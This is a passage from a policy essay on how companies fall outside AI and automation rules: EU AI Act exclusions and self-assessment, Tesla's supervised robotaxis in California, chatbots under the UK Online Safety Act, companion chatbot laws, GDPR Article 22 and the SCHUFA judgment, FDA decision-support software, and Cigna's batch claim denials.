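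Conversely, a system sold for civilian use leaves the Act's scope when an army uses it for defence. At least on paper, the exclusion therefore depends on how a system is used, and a product of military origin isn't permanently exempt. A recital can't override an article, but the words "exclusively" and "in so far" in Article 2(3) support the same reading.

The Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A spin-off company that sells schools a grading system built for university research is no longer doing research, and needs a conformity assessment like any other seller. This change of use is easier to police than the military one, because a sale leaves a record and the seller usually has the technical documents. It is less clear how far the research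 exclusions cover a developer's use of its own unreleased models in its daily work.

### Driver assistance and automated driving in California

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver in defined places and conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

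California regulates robotaxis through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it. The CPUC's draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking* explains that the DMV counts only Level 3 and above as autonomous. Level 2 cars neither need a DMV autonomous-vehicle permit nor qualify for one. Because the CPUC's autonomous-vehicle permits require a DMV permit, Level 2 cars fall outside both programmes.

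| Class | DMV autonomous-vehicle permit | CPUC permission for a company's own fleet | Trip reports under the CPUC's autonomous-vehicle programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Not required or available | Ordinary charter permit, as for limousines | No |
| Level 3 | Required | Charter permit and an autonomous programme with a driver | Yes |
| Levels 4 and 5 | Required | Charter permit and an autonomous programme, with or without a driver | Yes |

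The full route takes a long time. Under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, then applies for commercial deployment. For light vehicles, it must complete at least 50,000 test miles at each phase, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. For a driverless passenger service, CPUC staff then review a further application and the commissioners vote on it. Once in service, the company reports trip locations, mileage, idling and "stoppage events", in which a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help.

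Tesla took the shorter route by obtaining a charter permit in March 2025. It now sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name Robotaxi, in cars that run its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software with a person in the driver's seat. Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said in an interview that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" and that the person in the seat is simply the driver. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* reports that she confirmed Tesla does not have to file the data required of its driverless competitors, Waymo and Zoox.

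California's definition of an autonomous vehicle appears to depend on capability, because the Vehicle Code excludes assistance systems that are "not capable" of driving the car without a human's active control or monitoring. But regulators also use the SAE scale, which grades a feature by what its maker designed it to do, so purpose still matters. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reported that in January 2022 the DMV was reconsidering whether Tesla's software belonged under its autonomous-vehicle rules. Those rules would have required Tesla to disclose every crash on public roads.

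The DMV later took action against Tesla on the basis that the cars are not autonomous. In December 2025 it found that Tesla had broken state law by marketing driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* states that cars with those features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran, and still could not. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing. This corrected the marketing but did not close the reporting gap.

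The CPUC took up that gap in August 2025, when it asked whether companies that carry passengers in Level 2 cars should have to train drivers, obtain passengers' consent or buy more insurance. Waymo proposed that they also file the quarterly reports required of autonomous services with a driver. In its reply, Tesla (2025) accepted training and notice to passengers but opposed the reports, arguing that they would confuse two technologies and deter companies from using software that prevents crashes. It added that the CPUC could request data about particular trips, and that the federal road-safety agency already collects reports of serious Level 2 crashes.

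Some of this is persuasive. Waymo concedes that a Level 2 car needs a driver ready to take control, and Waymo would gain if a competitor had to do the same paperwork. But crash reports cover only the failures that end in a serious crash. Tesla's claim that a driver using its software is seven times less likely to have an accident comes from its own safety report. A fair comparison must account for where and when drivers switch the software on, and regular trip data would help outsiders make it.

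Tesla's Bay Area service is better described as a scope gap than as a bypass, because an attentive driver is a real safeguard and a chauffeured car is a different product from a driverless one. Software still does much of the driving in this commercial passenger service, and the public gets no regular data on how well it drives.

The gap has become harder to explain as Tesla has removed drivers elsewhere. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's cars had covered a million miles without supervision by September, and that the Bay Area remained the exception, where a person still rode along. If the Californian cars run similar software, Tesla might have a system that is "capable" in Austin but not in San Francisco. Tesla could reply that it has prepared its driverless service only for particular cities and that the supervised version is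 a different product.

Tesla does apply for permits where it wants to run empty cars. In August, Nevada approved its application for up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the county around Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). At the start of December, Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) still listed only Texas and Florida as states where Tesla carried riders in driverless cars.

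The California Public Utilities Commission's September 2026 draft, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as airports and the reinstatement of permits, but it doesn't settle the Level 2 questions and leaves the proceeding open. Besides data, a permit gives a regulator a way to restrict a service. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV issued the order in November, after Waymo's cars had entered active construction zones. The DMV can act against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences, but Tesla's Bay Area service doesn't need a deployment permit, so the DMV has no such permit to restrict.

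A newer Californian law, SB 1246, draws a similar line. From July 2028, it will require remote drivers of autonomous vehicles to be based in the United States and hold an American licence. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) explains that the law distinguishes these drivers from remote assistants, who send instructions to the car without taking direct control. Companies will therefore have a reason to design remote work as assistance, which may be safer in some cases, but nobody can tell that from the job's label alone.

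### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, so it acts as a safety gate for as long as a service runs. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes how it applied to chatbots. The Act covered a chatbot that people used as a search engine, to produce pornography, or within a service where users share content with each other. It generally didn't cover pictures and videos that a chatbot made without searching the internet, unless they were pornographic.

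The gap became clear when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Some of the images appeared in public threads, according to City AM's *Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act*, and the regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. The Act covered images in threads on Musk's social network, X, because they were content shared between users. If a user made a similar image in a private conversation and it fell short of pornography, the Act's duties might not apply, though the person pictured suffered a similar violation. Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked the power to deal with the tool itself.

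The Online Safety Act named the kinds of service it covered, and a new kind then became popular. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) calls this gap a "blind spot", which is more accurate than the government's word, "loophole", because nothing suggests that xAI designed Grok to stay outside the Act.

In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's illegal-content duties. The government added a power to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers extend the Act to chatbots it didn't yet cover. In the Commons debate of 14 April, the minister Sarah Jones said that chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

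MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reports that thirty-one organisations and individuals backed a proposal by Baroness Kidron to make deploying an unsafe chatbot a crime, and argued that the government's plan missed harms beyond illegal content. The House of Lords voted for criminal offences of this kind on 18 March. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the government preferred regulation, and in the Commons debate the government kept to its own amendment.

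The bill became law on 29 April, but MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) describes chatbots only as "set to be" brought under the illegal-content rules. A power to extend an Act covers nobody until ministers use it. They can do so without waiting for another bill, which is useful when products change quickly, but they can also delay, and regulations usually get less scrutiny than a bill. A duty written for a social network may also fit a chatbot badly. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, expected chatbots to need their own rules, in legislation he already considered too prescriptive.

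### Companion chatbots in California and China

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must publish details of the protocol.

The law then takes three groups out again, as the enacted text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* shows:

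- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance
- video-game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, excluded only customer-service bots.

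The exclusions for games and speakers are well designed because they depend on behaviour. A game character that starts to comfort a depressed player is no longer excluded, whatever its maker calls it. The business exclusion depends on use. It covers chatbots used "only" for the listed purposes, and Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that a chatbot whose use goes beyond them may lose its protection. Suppose an employee talks to a scheduling assistant every night about a divorce. The text doesn't settle whether one person's use turns a productivity tool into a companion. A cautious company can restrict such conversations or adopt the suicide protocol anyway. The protocol is probably the better choice, since an assistant that abruptly refuses to discuss distress could also do harm.

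China regulated AI companions through a separate set of rules. Its earlier rules on generative AI focused on content, algorithms and data protection, and offered little guidance on emotional dependence, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*. On 10 April 2026, five government agencies published interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026), a brief on a technology vendor's website, reports that the final version was narrower than the December 2025 draft. It left out customer-service bots and productivity tools but kept services that offer sustained emotional interaction.

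ByteDance and Alibaba then announced that they would remove user-made companions from their Doubao and Qwen apps on the day the measures took effect. Users had created these personas mostly for emotional company. Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, and that many users were unhappy. Just Security found that some parents whose small children had been using companions heavily were relieved.

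Withdrawing a feature is not a bypass, because a bypass requires deploying the feature. The earlier inequality compared passing a gate with bypassing it. Withdrawal is a third option, and it makes sense when both of the others would cost more than the feature earns. If a company removes an AI companion because it can't make the product safe for children, the rule has worked as intended.

However, the companies gave uncertainty as their reason, which makes the result less clearly a success. A company that can't tell what the gate requires may withdraw a product that would have passed. Its users lose something they valued, and regulators never learn whether the product was dangerous. Withdrawal could also become a bypass later. If Doubao's ordinary assistant will still play a devoted partner on request and remember the relationship the next day, users have the same companion under another name.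 Finding out would require tests of the remaining assistants and data on where the former users went.

### When an exclusion is justified

The strongest argument for excluding some products is proportionality. A bot that tracks parcels has little need of a suicide protocol, and thousands of small businesses would have to pay to write one. Gates that cover fewer products also let inspectors spend their time on the systems most likely to hurt someone.

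Another ground for exclusion is that some other law already covers the use or product. This claim needs checking in each case, because the other law may not require the same safety step. Tesla pointed to federal crash reports, but those don't supply the trip data that Waymo wanted. International law requires many states to review new types of weapons before use. That review is a substitute for part of the AI Act, but not for a check on the software an army might use to choose recruits, which the military exclusion could also cover.

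AI used for state security is the hardest to test from outside. Publishing how an intelligence system works could help the people it is meant to find, and EU states never gave the Union responsibility for national security. But secrecy is a reason to keep an assessment's results confidential, not to skip the assessment, and a member state could require a closed one under its own law.

### Function, foreseeable use and re-entry

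Legislatures can make exclusions harder to exploit by basing them on what a system does, as SB 243 does for game characters. To qualify, an operator then has to change how the system behaves, which is the purpose of the gate. This approach also makes the law broader. ZwillGen reads SB 243 as probably covering any language model that a user can prompt into human-like conversation over several turns, far more than the products people usually call companions.

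A middle option is to base the gate on foreseeable use, so that it applies if a reasonable operator would expect people to use the system in the risky way, even if the manual excludes that use. This covers providers that don't mention an obvious market. But companies and regulators will disagree about what was foreseeable, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. Usage records would help settle these disputes. For example, if a tenth of the conversations with a "productivity" bot are about loneliness, its operator can hardly claim that this use was unforeseeable.

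A function-based rule for ride-hailing in California could require reports whenever software does a large share of the driving on paid trips. If it applied to everyone, it would burden individual Uber drivers whose cars have good driver assistance. The CPUC could avoid most of this burden by limiting the duty to companies that supply both the software and the ride, since they already hold the data.

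Re-entry rules work only if someone can do the assessment when the use changes. Besides Recital 24, the AI Act has a general provision that a business becomes the provider of an ordinary system, with all the provider's duties, if it turns that system to a high-risk purpose. Both rules can leave those duties with a buyer that lacks the technical file. A better rule would require the maker of an excluded system to keep that file from the start and hand it over, confidentially if necessary, before anyone uses the system for a covered purpose. Contractors would have to do some paperwork for systems that never leave the army, but the police force in the earlier example would have a technical file to assess.

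## When adding a human reviewer takes a system out of scope

Tesla's Bay Area taxis stay outside California's autonomous-vehicle programmes because a person sits in the driver's seat. Under some other laws, a system with a human reviewer doesn't count as automated, so the safety gate doesn't apply. In other rules, human review is itself the safety step, as in the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a face-recognition match.

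Exempting systems that have a human reviewer can defeat the purpose of review. If a law requires safeguards only for automated decisions, an operator can avoid them by paying someone to approve the computer's results. The law then doesn't require that person to have training, time or the power to say no, so the cheapest reviewer is one who approves everything. New York City's hiring law, whose definition also depends on human discretion, has the same weakness.

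### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

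Under Article 22, human review can take a decision out of scope, and it is also a safeguard for decisions that remain in scope. A bank that has a clerk take part in every refusal may fall outside the article, and then it doesn't have to offer applicants the human intervention that the article guarantees.

European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under them, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber pointed to employees who reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

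### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks and other businesses a score predicting whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

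The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU found that the score met the conditions of Article 22. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The score was solely automated, since software produced it from personal data. It also affected OQ significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. A score on which a lender "draws strongly" is therefore itself an automated decision, whatever the lender does afterwards.

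The judges said they were worried about circumvention. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 22 to explain how the score worked, even though it had that information. The lender might have to explain the score but generally wouldn't know how it worked. Under the judgment, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions to produce such scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

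An operator can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to another company's staff, at least when those staff nearly always follow the automated score. The judgment gives no percentage for how often they must follow it. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. If lenders refused only 70% of low scorers, Article 22 might not apply. Whether it covers a scoring company thus depends on how often customers follow the score, which the company may not know.

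The court also left open how much a person must do to stop a decision from being solely automated, because nobody had reviewed the score itself. A bank that builds its own model and has an employee approve each refusal could argue that SCHUFA's case was different, since the judges stressed that three parties were involved, and this bank would hold all the information an applicant might want. An applicant could answer that an internal score affects her just as much if it settles the outcome. The applicant's argument seems to fit the purpose of Article 22 better, but the court didn't decide between the two.

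### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, and many devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. In December 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the conditions, all of which the software must meet:

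- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. This makes a review possible, but the condition concerns what the software is intended for, so a developer can satisfy it with good documentation that most doctors never open.

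The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as failing the independent-review condition because people in an emergency have less time to consider other information and may over-rely on the computer's suggestion, a tendency called automation bias. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can therefore escape FDA oversight, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical", so developers must guess where the line falls between a day and several years.

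The main relaxation in the January 2026 guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software could offer only a list of treatments. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier prescriptions. Such software is still legally a device. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, shows that the guidance is non-binding, so the FDA could tighten its policy again without a new statute.

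The change is sensible in that adding three poor answers to a good one doesn't help anyone. But a doctor can accept a single suggestion without thinking of an alternative, while a doctor given a list has to choose. Whether that is safe depends on how often doctors notice that the suggestion is wrong.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this by having 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, those figures were 82% and 46%.

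A doctor who can see the basis for an AI's recommendation may still miss its flaws. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, the reduction was 9.1 points, and the gap between the two reductions could be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence against the FDA's policy, because the FDA asks developers for more than highlighted images, and software that reads X-rays is a device anyway.

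Training didn't solve the problem either, according to a small trial in Pakistan that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them received correct advice from a language model on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%.

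These were exercises with no patient at risk, and real doctors can order another test or ask a colleague. The researchers also set the error rate far higher than it would be in a good product. That probably made the errors easier to catch, since a reviewer who has seen 500 correct suggestions has little reason to doubt the next one.

### Cigna's batch denials

The people in these experiments were trying to get the answer right, but a review process at the American health insurer Cigna apparently gave doctors almost no chance to do so, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the human reviewer is the safety gate.

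Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Former employees said that doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

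A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it easier to pay for cheap tests. Requiring a doctor's involvement had protected patients partly because it was expensive. Batch approval reduced C, the cost of the required step in the earlier inequality, to almost nothing, and Cigna started to refuse claims it had previously paid. When it considered adding one nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected 17,800 more denials a year and savings of about $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

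Cigna replied that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment and automatically pays 94% of claims. It said that PxDx only matches codes, without an algorithm or AI, and that medical directors review the claims that don't match. It also said that savings go to its clients and that doctors can resubmit claims with corrected codes. The 94% figure is relevant to how much harm the system does, but it doesn't show what the medical directors did with the remaining claims, and Cigna gave no alternative to the 1.2-second figure in its reply.

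The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of a lawsuit by patients against Cigna to continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The judge held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and he dismissed several of their other claims.

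In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, so no court has yet established how the doctors worked. If Cigna is right about the technology, a law on AI might not cover PxDx. A duty to have a doctor decide applies either way, which is an advantage of requiring a human decision regardless of the technology used.

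### Green's argument and a reply

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that these policies fail because people can't do the oversight they require. People defer to bad advice, reject good advice and are poor at telling one from the other. The policies may then do harm by reassuring the public. An agency can justify a flawed system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

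Green would require the agency, before deployment, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan. Without that evidence, the agency could not rely on a human reviewer to make the system acceptable.

The best evidence for exempting systems with a human reviewer comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave staff a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A pre-deployment check of the algorithm would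 not have caught the fault, because it arose in use.

One of the Cigna cases supports the same conclusion. A Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid.

The hotline staff and the independent doctor had information that the software had missed or got wrong, and they used it. According to the former employees, Cigna's medical directors saw no such information. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a related pattern across 106 experiments. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task. Human review can work, as Green's critics say, but Green is right that an operator should have to show that it does, because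 success depends on conditions that requiring a reviewer doesn't guarantee.

### Tests, time and override rates

A law can make its scope depend on whether the reviewer has any real influence on the outcome. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", though it also loosened the limits on many automated decisions. How often the reviewer agrees with the system is an imperfect measure of influence, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system will also nearly always agree with it. A better test is to plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security services already test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and a bank could do the same with wrong credit scores, provided it corrected them before they reached an applicant.

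A minimum review time is easier to enforce, but it costs more. Five minutes for each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for two months. Premiums would cover some of the cost. Reviewers can also wait out the five minutes without reading anything. Authority to overrule the system matters at least as much as review time, and it has to include freedom from pressure. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A rule against ranking reviewers by speed would cost far less than a five-minute minimum, though managers could still find other ways to hurry them.

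Published override rates would let outsiders spot a reviewer who never disagrees with the software. A rate near zero over many thousands of contested decisions deserves an investigation, but a higher rate doesn't prove that the review is good. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer reverses 50 decisions at random. The override rate equals the software's error rate, but on average the reviewer corrects 2.5 errors and creates 47.5 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 95. Regulators would need to publish the override rate alongside the results of appeals or of a second, independent check on a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed.

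None of these measures helps if adding the reviewer has already taken the system outside the law's scope. Legislatures could avoid that by applying the gate whenever software strongly influences an important decision, and treating human review as one of the gate's safeguards. This would extend the CJEU's approach to cover scores that a company produces and uses itself. The gate would also apply to many simple tools, such as a spreadsheet that ranks loan applications, and their users would need lighter duties.

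The FDA could make a narrower change for software that gives a single recommendation. Before agreeing not to enforce the device rules, it could ask the developer for a trial with planted errors, about as large as the one with 44 doctors in Pakistan. This would delay some useful products and cost small developers money, but much less than full device clearance usually does. If the doctors missed most of the errors, the developer would have to go through the ordinary device process.

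## Rules that let the operator decide whether it is covered

A law can cover a bank's credit model even when clerks approve its refusals, but someone still has to decide whether a particular product falls under the law. Under many AI rules, the operator makes that decision first, and often nobody else makes it.

An operator's decision that it isn't covered differs from a scope gap, because the text of the law may well cover the system. It isn't always plain non-compliance, since the operator may sincerely believe that the law doesn't apply. If the operator leaves no test or explanation, an outsider can't tell whether that belief is sincere or just convenient.

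Most laws depend to some extent on people judging how the law applies to them. But a tax authority receives returns even from companies that owe nothing, and it can compare them with what banks and employers report. A company that decides an AI law doesn't cover its product often files nothing. In the earlier inequality, R falls to the price of a lawyer's memo, and p depends on whether anyone asks to read that memo.

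### The four grounds in Article 6(3)

The EU AI Act starts from the position that a system intended for a use on the Annex III list is high-risk. Article 6(3) then lets the provider take the system out of that category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, gives four grounds, any one of which is enough:

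- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed uses

The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured text into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that flags marks that deviate from a teacher's usual pattern could qualify under the third ground.

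None of the grounds is available if the system profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or performance at work.

Under Article 6(4), a provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. It must give the assessment to a national authority on request, but doesn't need anyone's approval before selling the system. An authority that suspects a wrong classification can examine the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

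The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would prevent providers from escaping the high-risk category "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A reviewer's role would matter only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. Providers that split a product into modules and claim an exemption for each would have to classify the modules as one system if together they influence a decision on the Annex III list.

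The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the four grounds should be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A narrow reading would help an authority challenge a provider's claim, although the guidelines don't bind courts. It would have less effect on claims that no authority has reviewed.

### What the 2026 amendments did to registration

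In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempted systems. *Modificacion del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025) reproduces the Commission's reasoning that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden". The argument is circular because the only evidence that a particular system poses no significant risk is the provider's own assessment, and registration is how an authority learns that there is an assessment to check.

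Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register after objections from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The final text of the European Union's amending law calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it cuts what a provider has to register.

The original list of information a provider had to enter, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included the member states where it sold the system and a short summary of why it treated the system as not high-risk. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits both. A provider still has to enter its name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, whether the system is on the market, and which of the four conditions it relies on.

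The database will therefore show that a provider calls its product "preparatory", but not why. A national authority won't be able to tell from the entry whether anyone sells the product in its country, which makes it easier for each of the 27 member states to leave the checking to another.

The missing summaries may also make the exemption harder to narrow. Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete one of the four grounds if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Researchers could have looked for such evidence in thousands of short summaries. Most of it will now have to come from authorities that request the full assessments one by one. Article 6 doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so nobody can yet count how many providers use the exemption.

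### A CV-sorting tool called "preparatory"

Suppose a company sells software that ranks 1,000 applications for a hospital job from most to least promising. The company registers it as preparatory because a recruiter reads the CVs and decides whom to interview.

The Annex III list includes software that analyses and filters job applications, so the company needs the exemption. The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory work, the output of which should have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The order of the CVs has a large effect, because if the recruiter stops after the first 100, the software has in practice rejected the other 900 people.

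The profiling exception is a second obstacle, because ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job evaluates their performance at work. The system is therefore high-risk even if the recruiter reads every CV. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that this excludes a substantial proportion of HR tools from the exemption, since most use personal data to evaluate individuals.

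If the software only translated the CVs, put them into a common layout and listed them in order of arrival, the exemption would probably apply. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a version that sets aside applicants without a nursing licence. The company could argue that the software only checks a fact and doesn't evaluate anyone. But the software does filter applications, and if it misreads a foreign licence, a qualified nurse loses her chance at the job. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether this version is exempt, and the provider's own lawyer makes the decision.

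The ranking version and the translation version could look almost identical in the database. Both entries might give the purpose as "organises applications for recruiters" and cite the fourth condition. Under the original rules, the company would also have had to summarise why its product was preparatory. It would then have had to either mention the ranking, which would have attracted attention, or leave it out and risk an authority treating the summary as misleading.

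A bolder company might not register at all. It could call its product "document management software", leave recruitment out of the stated purpose and claim that the system isn't on the Annex III list, in which case even the duty to register wouldn't apply.

### Wachter's criticism and the cost of outside review

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, calls the exemption an "assessment-based loophole". In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), she writes that earlier drafts applied the high-risk duties by default to any system developed for a listed use. Parliament and the Council added the provider's assessment during the negotiations, although Parliament's legal office had criticised the idea.

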